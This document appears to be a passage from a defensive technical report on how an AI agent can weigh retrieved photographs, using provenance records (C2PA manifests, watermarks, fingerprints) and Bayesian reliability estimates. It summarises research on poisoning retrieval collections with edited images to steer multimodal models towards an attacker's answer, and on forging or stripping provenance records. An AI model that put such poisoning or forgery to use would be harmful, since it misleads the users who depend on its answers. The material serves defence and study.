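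### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Liang and colleagues, Shereen and colleagues, Ju and colleagues, and Edemacu and Shokri describe opportunities for such poisoning but report no case of it in a system that people use. Edemacu and Shokri point to shop listings and news archives, where the pictures may be fixed while staff or outsiders can still edit the text. Shereen and colleagues mention insiders who can add files to a company's collection, and outsiders who can add them to public sites that companies copy.

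All of the experiments begin with the false item already in the collection. On the open web, a site's moderators might delete it or a search engine might rank it too low to matter, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent there would meet a poisoned image. A successful attack could also be hard to notice, because someone who asks about the pub's downspouts would get a plausible colour and a photograph that appears to confirm it.

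## What can provenance records tell an agent about an image?

An edited photograph of the town hall may show no sign of the editing, so an agent needs another way to learn its history. Provenance is the record of where an image came from and what people or software did to it. A signed manifest carries that record with the file, a watermark hides a signal in the pixels, and a fingerprint lets software look the picture up in a database. These methods can rule out some of the ways a photograph misleads, but they can't establish what colour the town hall's doors are today.

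### The signed manifest

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA (2025) describes provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content" and intends its standard to be voluntary. The record is called a C2PA manifest, and products show it to users as a Content Credential.

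Suppose a council photographer takes a picture of the red doors with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software then builds the manifest:

1. It writes a list of assertions, such as the camera model, the time and place, and whether AI made or changed any part of the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if any of the protected bytes change.
3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it.
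4. It attaches a certificate, which links the public key to a particular device, program or organisation.
5. It can also send a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent server that signs this hash together with the current time.

In simplified form,

$$h = H(x_P), \qquad s = \text{Sign}_{\text{camera}}(A, h), \qquad t = \text{Sign}_{\text{authority}}(H(s), \tau)$$

where *x_P* is the protected part of the file, *H* the hash function, *A* the list of assertions, *s* the camera's signature, *t* the timestamp and *τ* the time on the authority's clock. A program that checks manifests, known as a validator, computes *h* again from the file it received, checks *s*, and makes sure that the signer's certificate is on a trust list. If everything matches, the agent knows whose key signed the file and that the protected part has not changed since.

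The agent does not know that the assertions are true. Somebody with an accepted certificate could take an old photograph of the doors, add an assertion that it shows them in 2026, and sign both. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, also says that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

The signer's identity can matter more than the validity of the signature. The British government announced in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* in October 2026 that it was testing the technology on some of its own content. If a council did the same, an agent could get a picture of the council's doors from a source that should know their colour. A certificate that names only a photo app doesn't provide that assurance.

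The timestamp in a provenance record, like a picture's first appearance online, sets only a latest possible date for the photograph. If somebody signs a twenty-year-old picture this morning, it gets this morning's timestamp.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A manifest is stored in the image file separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't include it. A watermark survives a screenshot because an encoder writes it into the pixels themselves, through changes too small for people to notice. A decoder later recovers the hidden message, which may describe the image's origin or contain a reference number that leads to a stored manifest.

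Meta's Pixel Seal hides a 256-bit watermark in an image. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the watermark as present if the decoder recovers about 75% of those bits, or 192. An unmarked image should match about half of them by chance. If each match were an independent coin toss, the probability of 192 or more matches would be less than one in a trillion, so accidental detections should be extremely rare.

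Someone who figures out how a watermark works can add it to a genuine photograph, and a capable attacker can remove it from an AI-made image. Detecting a watermark therefore suggests that the pixels passed through a system that adds it, but failing to detect one is weak evidence of where they came from.

Fingerprinting can identify an image without adding anything to the file. Software computes a "soft" hash from a simplified version of the picture and compares it with the hashes in a database. A resized copy gives the same or a similar hash. Different pictures sometimes share a hash, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

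They also warn that a small edit, perhaps turning green doors red, can change an image's meaning without changing its fingerprint. A match then shows that the database holds a very similar picture, but its doors may be a different colour. The match is still useful if the agent can retrieve the stored version and compare the two.

| Method | Where the information is | Does it survive resizing or recompression? | What a positive result shows |
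|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | In the file, beside the pixels | No, because the hash no longer matches | Whose key signed the file, and that the protected part is unchanged |
| Watermark | In the pixels | Usually | That the picture probably passed through a system that adds the mark |
| Fingerprint | In a separate database | Usually | That the database holds a very similar picture |

### Joining a manifest to a watermark

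Young and colleagues examined what a checker could conclude from an image's signature, watermark and stored fingerprint together. They assumed that a secure online service had generated the image and created all three, then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get, allowing for attacks and errors.

Twenty of the combinations gave high confidence that the file and its assertions had not changed since signing. In 16 of these, the attached manifest was valid, which was enough regardless of the other checks. In the other four, the manifest was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. Combining manifests with watermarks can therefore recover an image's provenance after someone has stripped or replaced its manifest. A fingerprint never gave high confidence without a valid attached manifest or a watermark.

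These are logical possibilities, so "20 of 60" doesn't mean that a third of real images would pass. The rescue is also of limited use for web images because it requires an exact match. If a website has recompressed the town hall photograph, the watermark may still lead to the original manifest, but the hashes will differ. The validator can't distinguish harmless compression from repainted doors. Young and colleagues class such results as low-confidence and advise against showing them to the public. An agent could still use such a result if it compares the doors with those in the stored original.

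### Why a camera is harder to trust than a data centre

The Microsoft analysis assumes signing happens in a data centre, where administrators have reason to protect the process. The owner of an offline device has more control and may be the attacker. On an ordinary PC, the owner can replace or alter the signing program. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the private key, but not always from using it to sign something else.

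Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras can't support high-confidence results. They recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware that run the signing program out of the owner's reach. They consider the problem more manageable on phones, whose operating systems can report tampering.

Later evidence weakens the case for trusting provenance records from phones. For *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) took control of a phone and made its genuine key sign an AI-made picture. The published picture validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines. YouTube also labelled one of Buchanan's forged videos "captured with a camera", though the label later disappeared.

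Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can show how secure the signing device is. This helps an agent because a credential from a well-protected phone should be harder to forge than one from a laptop. But Buchanan's picture would have been in the stronger category. The rating describes how difficult an attack should be, and a newly discovered weakness can make it too high until the coalition or the manufacturer responds.

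### Making real images look false

Attackers can also exploit how people and software interpret an accurate record. In what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, someone makes a real image appear synthetic or a synthetic one appear real.

An attacker could get an agent to ignore a true photograph of the red doors without putting anything false in the manifest. The attacker uses an AI tool to change a small patch of sky, and the tool signs an accurate statement that AI modified the picture. If the validator displays only "AI-edited" and the agent discards everything with that label, the agent will under-rely on the photograph and keep answering "green".

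An agent can address this by reading more of the manifest, which can record which region changed and include a thumbnail of the earlier version. The agent can then check whether the edit changed the doors. The same problem can arise without an attacker, since some phone apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

An attacker can make an AI-generated picture look real by removing its manifest and watermark, then signing it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. An up-to-date trust list helps only after someone has noticed and reported the theft. A photograph's EXIF data is even easier to change because no signature protects it. An agent should treat an EXIF date as a claim by whoever last handled the file. Young and colleagues recommend that public validation tools leave out EXIF data.

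### Weaknesses in the standard itself

In April 2026, a team led from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). They analysed version 2.2 of the C2PA specification mathematically and tested several validators. They conclude that C2PA does not meet its two security goals, which are to make tampering detectable in the manifest and in the protected part of the file.

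They also judge it against three goals of their own: validators should agree with each other, should agree with the signer about the timestamp, and should detect a change anywhere in the file. The coalition never promised these, but an agent that relies on a date or location needs them.

**Dates.** The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signature refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp without breaking the signature. The researchers did this, and a validator displayed the altered date without any warning. A replacement from an honest timestamp authority would have a later time, which could make an old photograph of the doors look recently signed.

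*How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) demonstrated a related failure in October, using a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. Buchanan had edited the numbers after the draw. The signature and timestamp were genuine, but they protected a part of the file that did not include the picture. None of the validators Buchanan could find flagged this. Before trusting a valid result, software should check that the protected part includes all the pixels.

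The standard lets a signer leave some of the file unprotected, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one photograph, and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false one without detecting the change. This weakness removes one of the few direct checks an agent has for mislabelling, such as when a photograph shows a different town hall.

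If a signing key is stolen or misused, the issuer can revoke its certificate. To protect privacy, the standard makes it optional for validators to check for this. The only permitted check asks a server about a particular certificate, which could reveal what someone is examining. The researchers would prefer validators to download a list of all revoked certificates, but the standard forbids this.

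Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-made image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's validator still showed the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. An agent's answer could therefore depend on which validator its developer had installed, even though the coalition had certified both.

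The provenance record of an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. At least some such failures result from expired certificates. An agent that treats every failed validation as tampering would wrongly reject images that failed only because a certificate had expired.

These demonstrations show that the failures can happen in products people use, but not how common the failures are. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for legal evidence, financial disclosures or journalism. That seems justified where one forged picture could do serious damage. But for a question about paint, a file with an imperfect signature is still better evidence than one of unknown origin.

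C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply. It lists changes to validation and tamper detection in version 2.3, released in January 2026, and the researchers confirm that C2PA adopted some of their suggestions. They say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A valid manifest can also conflict with the image's watermark. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, added Pixel Seal watermarks, and signed them with two manifests. One labeled the image as created by AI, while the other labeled it as edited in a photo editor and omitted the field for its source.

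Both manifests were valid, because the standard does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image. Producing the misleading one required no forged signature. A validator that reads only the manifest would find nothing wrong, and neither would a watermark detector that ignores it. The two results have to be compared:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | No evidence either way | Probably AI-made, with no signed account of its history |
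| **Valid manifest** | Only the signer's account | Consistent if the manifest declares AI, contradictory if it doesn't |

Nemecek and colleagues' software made this comparison on 3,500 test images and classified all of them correctly. The comparison is therefore easy once both signals are readable, but the test was simpler than conditions on the web. The researchers knew which watermark to look for, and every image was AI-made, even those standing in for authentic photographs. The researchers also used a self-signed certificate, which a validator with a strict trust list would reject.

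On the web, an agent would need a decoder for every watermark it might encounter, and if an attacker removed the watermark, the agent would have nothing to compare with the manifest. If the manifest and watermark contradict each other, the agent can conclude that at least one is false or incomplete, but it needs other evidence to decide which. The contradiction doesn't prove that the picture is fake, because someone may have copied an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph or used an AI tool to edit one corner of it.

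### How many images have a usable record?

An agent will often find no provenance record for an image. C2PA has more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates, but those figures count organisations and don't show how many images carry records. Young and colleagues expected most files to have no verifiable provenance until adoption spreads.

Not all image generators add provenance records, even though they could do so automatically. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit by Rijsbosch and others in which 38% of the generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

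An image can also lose its manifest on the way to the agent. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal of the manifest, and some social media sites strip such data from uploads. In February 2026, Young and colleagues shared one signed, AI-made image on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed its credential automatically. Their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube show an AI label that the uploader had chosen to add. The comparison covers what users see, so a platform that doesn't display the credential may still keep the manifest in the file.

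Outside software can read any manifest that survives. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, maintains free tools for this, and its *Changelog* lists releases up to June 2026.

Watermark detectors are harder to access. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before a company opens its detector to the public, because attackers can learn from repeated queries how to defeat the watermark. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* now links to a public verification tool, but a tool built for people may not accept automated requests. A developer has to check each provider's terms, and a "no watermark" result should always specify which watermarks the software could detect.

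Marking laws may lead to more images carrying provenance data, mainly AI-made ones. According to Young and colleagues' summary from January 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in machine-readable form from August 2026. Masnick reported in Techdirt that August that the EU's rules had already led Anthropic to watermark text. South Korea's labelling law took effect in January 2026. California's AI Transparency Act, which could still be amended when the summary appeared, requires hidden disclosures in AI output from August 2026. From January 2027 it requires large platforms to keep and display standard provenance data where feasible, and from 2028 makers of new cameras must give users the option to include it. The platform rule could help agents most, because it addresses the problem of manifests being lost when images are uploaded. None of these laws makes an unmarked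 image trustworthy, since an attacker can use an open model that adds no mark.

### Apple's Reference Image

Apple announced a different system with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA records begin after capture, so a compromise anywhere in the chain of edits can corrupt them without a viewer noticing. It also argues that the records can expose photographers in dangerous places by linking a picture to a person or device.

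*Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how the alternative works. Gregory helped develop earlier tools of this kind, worked on C2PA's analysis of possible harms, and received a briefing from Apple before the launch.

The photographer switches the camera to a special mode. Before any other software can process the sensor's raw data, the sensor signs it together with the earliest possible time of capture. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and the phone soon adds the latest possible time of capture. This bundle stays on the phone as a "digital negative".

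If the photographer chooses to develop the negative, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the picture only enough to make it viewable, and sign the resulting Reference Image. Every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't identify the phone or its owner. The photographer also keeps the normal photograph, and anything edited out of it remains visible in the Reference Image.

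For an agent worried about old photographs, the two time limits are the most useful part:

$$\tau_{\text{earliest}} \leq \text{time of capture} \leq \tau_{\text{latest}}$$

An ordinary C2PA timestamp gives at most the latest time the photograph could have been taken. If the earliest possible time, *τ*_earliest, falls after the model's training cutoff, the photograph is more recent than the model's training data.

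The system doesn't use location for verification, so a valid Reference Image could still show another town hall. It could also show a screen or a print. If somebody photographs an edited picture of the town hall, the sensor will accurately record red doors. Apple analyses the raw data for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that its technical paper doesn't specify whether this analysis covers photographs of screens. A few weeks before the launch, Buchanan predicted that attackers might turn to this method if Apple's hardware proved harder to compromise.

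Apple can revoke every image from a sensor if its pictures drift too far from what the sensor should physically produce. This lets Apple respond to a compromised camera, but the decision relies on a private AI model that outsiders can't inspect.

For now, an agent will rarely benefit from Apple's Reference Image mode. The mode is optional and works on a new, expensive phone. In September, Apple had only promised support for viewing the images in other companies' software. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) also reports launch restrictions in China and the EU.

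### Why a missing record means little

With so few signed images, the absence of a credential hardly distinguishes a true photograph from a false one. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that a photograph is equally likely to be faithful or misleading. Let *c* be the share of faithful photographs that arrive with a valid credential, and assume for simplicity that misleading ones never do. If the agent finds no credential, then

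$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{no credential}) = \frac{1-c}{(1-c)+1}$$

If *c* is 2%, the probability falls only from 50% to 49.5%. If *c* were 90%, it would fall to about 9%. Both coverage figures are invented, but they show why a missing record, which is almost no evidence now, could become strong evidence as coverage grows.

A single source may also sign most of its images even though most images on the web are unsigned. If a council signs every photograph it publishes, an agent has reason to doubt an unsigned picture under the council's name, unless the picture came from a site that strips manifests.

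Some people also have good reasons to leave out provenance records. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to anonymously give journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing. The filmmaker's production software supports C2PA and asked for a name and email address during installation. An agent that penalised every missing credential would be biased against sources who remove identifying information to protect themselves.

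### When to check, and what to conclude

An agent can also destroy a record before checking it. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, offer a way to measure this risk. They define the durability of a signal *s* as the probability that a checker can still recover it after the image has travelled a particular route:

$$D(s) = \Pr\big[V_s(T(x)) = 1 \mid V_s(x) = 1\big]$$

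Here *x* is the original image, and *T* is a change drawn from those that typically occur along the route, such as compression or cropping. *V_s* equals 1 when the check for the signal succeeds.

If a pipeline re-encodes every image, an attached manifest will fail validation because its hash will no longer match, even when the picture looks identical. Watermarks are more durable. Nemecek and colleagues compressed, cropped or simulated screenshots of their watermarked pictures, and their software still classified all 1,500 altered images correctly.

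The system should therefore check the manifest when it first receives the file, before resizing the picture for storage or for the vision-language model. An agent that browses through screenshots also has to download the image file itself, preferably from the page that first published it, because a screenshot contains none of the original file's manifest.

The system should store the validation result with the image, including the signer, the dates, the security level, the recorded edits, the parts the hash protects, and the validator it used. It should also keep the original file, because the issuer may later revoke the certificate. A dated record of a successful check is useful if the certificate expires and the unchanged image stops validating.

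The agent can then draw these conclusions about a photograph of red doors:

| State of the record | What the agent may infer | What it still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with strong hardware signing | A camera probably captured this picture, and the protected part has not changed since signing | Whether it shows the right building, how old it is, and whether the camera was pointing at a screen |
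| Valid, with weak signing | Somebody with access to the key signed this file, and the protected part has not changed since | Whether the signer is trustworthy and the assertions are true |
| Valid and declared AI-made or AI-edited | An AI tool created the picture or changed some of it | Whether AI changed the doors. A wholly generated picture is no evidence of their colour |
| Contradictory | At least one of the records is false or incomplete | Which one, using an earlier copy or an independent photograph |
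| Broken | The file has changed since signing, or the validator doesn't accept the signature or certificate | Whether the cause was tampering, ordinary resizing or an expired certificate, and whether an intact copy exists |
| Absent | Almost nothing, unless the source normally signs its images | The picture's date, place and origin, from its source page, earlier copies or other photographs |

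## How much weight should a retrieved image get?

Provenance records and dates can affect a photograph's credibility, but the agent still has to decide how far to move from "green" towards "red". Bayes' rule gives a standard for this. The agent multiplies its odds for an answer before seeing the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is true divided by its probability if the answer is false.

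Suppose the model's closed-book probabilities are 80% for green and 20% for red, so the prior odds of red are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The agent then retrieves a photograph and reads the doors in it as red. The likelihood ratio depends on the reliability *r*, the rate *e* at which the model misreads a faithful picture, and the chance *s* that an unfaithful picture shows this particular answer.

If the doors are red, the model can read red from a faithful picture, with probability *r*(1 − *e*), or from an unfaithful one that happens to show red, with probability (1 − *r*)*s*. If the doors are green, it reads red only by misreading a faithful picture, with probability *re*, or because an unfaithful one shows red. The ratio is therefore

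$$LR = \frac{r(1-e) + (1-r)s}{re + (1-r)s}$$

Most of this model comes from *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002), which treats a laboratory instrument as either fully reliable or a randomiser that gives a positive result with a fixed probability, whatever the truth. That probability corresponds to *s*. The formula here adds a misreading term because a vision-language model can misread an image. For simplicity, it allows only two possible colours and uses the same misreading rate for both.

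### The doors, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.02. If unfaithful pictures arise at random, perhaps because a search returned the wrong town hall, each might show any of about ten colours, so *s* is 0.1. If an attacker chose the picture to make the agent answer red, *s* is 1.

| Belief before the photograph | Source of unfaithful photographs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of red afterwards |
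|---|---|---|---|
| 80% green | Random errors (*s* = 0.1) | 31.9 | 89% |
| 80% green | An attacker (*s* = 1) | 8.3 | 68% |
| 95% green | Random errors (*s* = 0.1) | 31.9 | 63% |
| 95% green | An attacker (*s* = 1) | 8.3 | 30% |

Although the photograph is 90% reliable in every row, the agent's conclusion should range from fairly sure of red to fairly sure of green. In practice, *s* usually lies between the extremes. If attackers account for a fifth of unfaithful pictures and random errors for the rest, *s* is 0.28, and an agent that was 80% sure of green should become 83% sure of red.

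The same calculation also changes how much the agent should trust the photograph. In the last row, the probability that the picture is faithful falls from 90% to 38% once the model reads red, because red was so unlikely. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested this part of Bovens and Hartmann's model on people and found that they revised their trust in a source when it reported something unlikely. If an agent lowers *r* because red is surprising and then applies the formula, it wrongly counts the surprise twice, once in *r* and once in the prior.

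An attacker can exploit a model's prior by choosing a false answer that the model already finds plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt such errors more often than other errors that appear equally often. A model that followed Bayes' rule would have the same weakness. If it considered purple doors nearly impossible, a forged photograph of red doors would be more likely to convince it than one of purple doors.

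### Why a vivid picture has a limit

When *s* is 1, the ratio simplifies to

$$LR = \frac{1 - re}{1 - r + re} \leq \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Against an attacker, a photograph with a reliability of 0.9 can therefore multiply the odds by 10 at most. A sharper picture reduces *e*, but eliminating misreading altogether only raises the ratio from 8.3 to 10, so better information about where the picture came from helps more than better vision. Sharpness matters much more when errors are random, where the same improvement raises the ratio from 31.9 to 91.

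DNA evidence has the same kind of limit. A coincidental match might happen once in a billion comparisons, but if the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000, a reported match can multiply the odds that the suspect left the DNA by only about 1,000.

The limit also shows how reliable a picture has to be to change the answer. With *s* at 1 and *e* at 0.02, an agent that began 80% confident in green will find red more likely only if *r* exceeds 77%. For an agent that began at 95%, *r* must exceed 97%. An agent might instead simply believe what it sees. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that accepting a statement as true amounts to giving its source a reliability of one, after which no further evidence can change the belief.

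### Old images and old memories

Reliability concerns the present fact, so it falls as a photograph ages. If the fact has a constant probability *c* of changing each year, then

$$r_t = r_0(1-c)^t$$

where *r*₀ is the reliability of a new picture and *t* is its age in years. With a 10% chance of repainting each year, the doors in a three-year-old photograph have a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of still being the same colour. For a photograph from twenty years ago, the chance is 12%. If *r*₀ is 0.9, the three-year-old picture has a reliability of 0.66, and with random errors it should move an agent from 20% to 78% red instead of 89%.

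The 10% rate is an assumption, and the right rate depends on the fact in question. A building's height hardly ever changes, but a shop's prices may change within weeks. The rate may also vary over time, for example if a council repaints every eight years.

When a picture has no date, the agent should work out the chance that it is still current at each possible age and average those chances, rather than averaging the ages first. A photograph that is equally likely to be one or twenty years old has a 51% chance of being current. Using the average age of 10.5 years would give 33%. An agent can often reduce this uncertainty by opening the source page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with search tools often answer from search snippets without opening the pages, and that these answers are more likely to be out of date.

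The model's own knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose a model is 95% sure of green, but its information is four years old. At the same 10% rate, the chance that the doors are still green is 0.95 × 0.9⁴, or 62%. The agent should make this correction before it applies the likelihood ratio. Otherwise, it will discount an old photograph for its age but treat equally old knowledge as current.

### Copies are not extra witnesses

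An agent can multiply the odds twice if it has two independent photographs. If errors are random, a second picture of red doors would raise the probability of red from 89% to 99.6%. A copy of the first picture would leave it at 89%.

Language models often fail to distinguish copies of a report from independent confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, in text only. Replacing one report with three identical reprints from different outlets raised the share of false claims accepted from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Copies are also common. The researchers' software linked 18.9% of 200,000 sampled news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. It missed every article that a language model had reworded.

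Between exact copies and independent sources there are many intermediate cases. For measurements with normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the number of independent sources that *k* dependent ones are worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the sources' errors. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above two. The formula is only a rough guide for the doors, because colours are not measurements of this kind.

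Telling a model to count each source once can also make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues gave models six yes-or-no reports from two sources and told them how strongly each source's reports were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly. When the reports were independent, this raised the mean squared error of their probabilities by 0.044, so answers that had been almost exact were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse with independent reports but improved with exact copies. A system that removes near-identical pictures should therefore keep different photographs of the same doors.

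Two reports are usually better evidence when they come from different sources, but Bovens and Hartmann found an exception. When a source is probably unreliable, and an unreliable source would rarely give this answer, hearing the answer from it twice suggests that it isn't answering at random. In their model, the exception requires (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) to exceed ½, where *r* is the source's reliability and *s* is the chance that an unreliable source gives this answer. No source with a reliability above ½ can meet this condition.

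Photographs with independent errors can still all go out of date at once. Suppose ten tourists photographed the doors in the same summer three years ago. They are unlikely to have all edited their pictures the same way, so together the pictures can establish what colour the doors were that summer. But if the council has since repainted the doors, all ten are out of date. If the chance of a change is 10% a year, there is only a 73% chance that the colour has lasted, however many of the photographs agree.

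The model's memory may be as outdated as an old photograph it retrieves. If its training data included pictures from the same period, the photograph provides little independent support when it agrees with the model's memory.

### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

The agent's prior affects the result as much as the photograph does. In the case with an attacker, an agent that started out 80% confident in green ended up 68% confident in red, while one that started at 95% ended up only 30% confident in red. If a model reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time on such questions, the agent should start from 80%.

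A developer can estimate this correction by asking the model many questions with known answers, without retrieval, then grouping its answers by stated confidence and measuring what fraction of each group is correct. The questions should resemble the ones the agent will face, because a model may be well calibrated on capital cities but poorly on door colours.

The agent should also record its confidence before it sees the photograph. Confidence reported afterwards may already reflect the photograph, in which case multiplying it by the likelihood ratio would count the photograph twice. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also found that conflicting evidence can make a model's stated confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

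### Answer, abstain or check again

A probability of 68% for red doesn't settle what the agent should do. The standard rule for abstaining is Chow's rule, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. In the form given in *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs *λ*. The system abstains when

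$$\max_y P(y \mid \text{evidence}) \leq 1 - \lambda$$

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the agent should answer only when its best answer is more than 80% likely. It would answer "red" at 89% and abstain at 68%. If abstaining is two fifths as bad, it should answer in both cases.

A benchmark can build the same rule into its scoring. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) describes evaluations that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. An agent that is 68% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

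An agent can also pay for more evidence. A further check is worth its cost *C* if it reduces the expected loss by more than that:

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)] - \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a) \mid z]\Big] > C$$

Here *L*(*a*) is the loss from action *a*, and *z* is the result of the check. Suppose the agent is 68% sure of red and the wrong paint would waste £100. Ordering red paint now has an expected loss of about £32. A phone call that settles the question would be worth up to £32. A check that is right 90% of the time would reduce the expected loss to £10, so it would be worth up to £22.

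If the shop accepts returns for a £10 fee, the expected loss from ordering immediately is only about £3, so a £5 phone call isn't worth making. When the agent can't undo an action, the expected loss is larger, which justifies more checking. But checking also causes delay, and an agent that phones the town hall before every reversible purchase is too cautious.

A check has no value if its result can't change the agent's action. An agent that is 95% sure of green would still favour green after one contradictory result from a source that is right 90% of the time. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) applies the same threshold in a training benchmark with two possible answers, where the model should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. Two independent 90% checks that both contradicted the agent would make it switch, so a series of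 checks can be worthwhile even when one alone is not.

### Always follow or always ignore?

Some systems can't estimate reliability separately for each image and have to follow all of them or none. Liang and colleagues do not calculate which policy is better, but the averages from their tests of edited photographs make the sum possible. If *f* is the share of used images that are poisoned, following images gives an accuracy of (1 − *f*)*A*_clean + *fA*_poisoned. This equals the closed-book accuracy when

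$$f^* = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{closed}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{poisoned}}}$$

The paper reports how often a poisoned picture produced the attacker's answer, but not how often the models still answered correctly. On average they gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time, so their accuracy was somewhere between 0% and 30.2%. This uncertainty gives a range for the break-even point:

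| Questions | Closed-book accuracy | With a genuine picture | With a poisoned picture | Break-even share of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.3% | 83.6% | At most 30.2% | 41–64% |
| Easy | 78.1% | 93.4% | At most 36.7% | 16–27% |
| Hard | 20.6% | 73.7% | At most 23.6% | 72% or more |

Across all the questions, always following retrieved images is more accurate than always ignoring them, until poisoned images make up 41% to 64% of those used. On easy questions, the threshold is much lower, at 16% to 27%, because the model has less to gain from following images and more to lose. On hard questions, closed-book accuracy is so low that following images might be no worse than ignoring them even if every image were poisoned.

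These figures are probably too favourable to following images. The genuine images in the test clearly showed the answer, but ordinary searches often return images that don't, which would reduce the benefit of following genuine images and lower the break-even point. The calculation also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, although an attacker's chosen answer may do more damage than a random mistake.

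A low average poisoning rate can also hide a high risk for a particular question. One edited photograph in a collection of 30,000 is about 0.003% of it. Yet in the shared-embedding tests by Liang and colleagues, it ranked first for at least two thirds of the targeted questions, a rate above the whole break-even range. An agent asked about the Bull & Stirrup's downspouts needs the probability of poisoning for that question, which the collection's average barely helps to estimate.

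The stakes may also differ between questions. If one in 1,000 of the images the agent uses is poisoned, following images is still the better policy overall unless the targeted questions matter roughly 700 to 1,800 times as much as the others. A difference that large is unlikely for a set of trivia questions, but plausible if most questions are about paint colours and the targeted one is about the account number for a large payment.

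Training a model to be generally more or less willing to follow sources has a similar limitation. As Yang and Yeung increased a setting that controlled a small Qwen model's responsiveness to sources, its use of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of uninformative ones fell from 85% to 0%. Training on examples with different stated reliabilities worked better, raising the model's rate of correct decisions from 64% to 84%.

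### What if nobody knows the reliability?

An agent should estimate *r* even for a photograph on an unfamiliar website, where no one can look it up. Whether the agent follows the photograph or ignores it, it gives the image some weight, and that weight depends on an assumption about *r*. An explicit estimate makes the assumption visible. The estimate will be imprecise, though, and putting it into a precise formula can give false confidence.

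The agent can instead use ranges, such as 0.7 to 0.95 for *r* and 0.1 to 1 for *s*. If it starts from 80% green, the probability of red is then between 44% and 91%. If the agent would take the same action throughout that range, it doesn't need a better estimate. Here its action might change within the range, which is a reason to make the phone call.

A worst-case rule chooses the action whose highest expected loss across the range is smallest. With £100 at stake, the highest expected loss might be £56 for ordering red paint, £91 for ordering green, and £5 for a phone call that settles the question. The agent should therefore phone, or order red if it can't. If the range is very wide, the rule can favour the photograph too much. If *r* could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, the highest expected loss would be £80 for ordering red and still £91 for ordering green. An agent that couldn't phone would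 therefore order red, even if the photograph was probably worthless.

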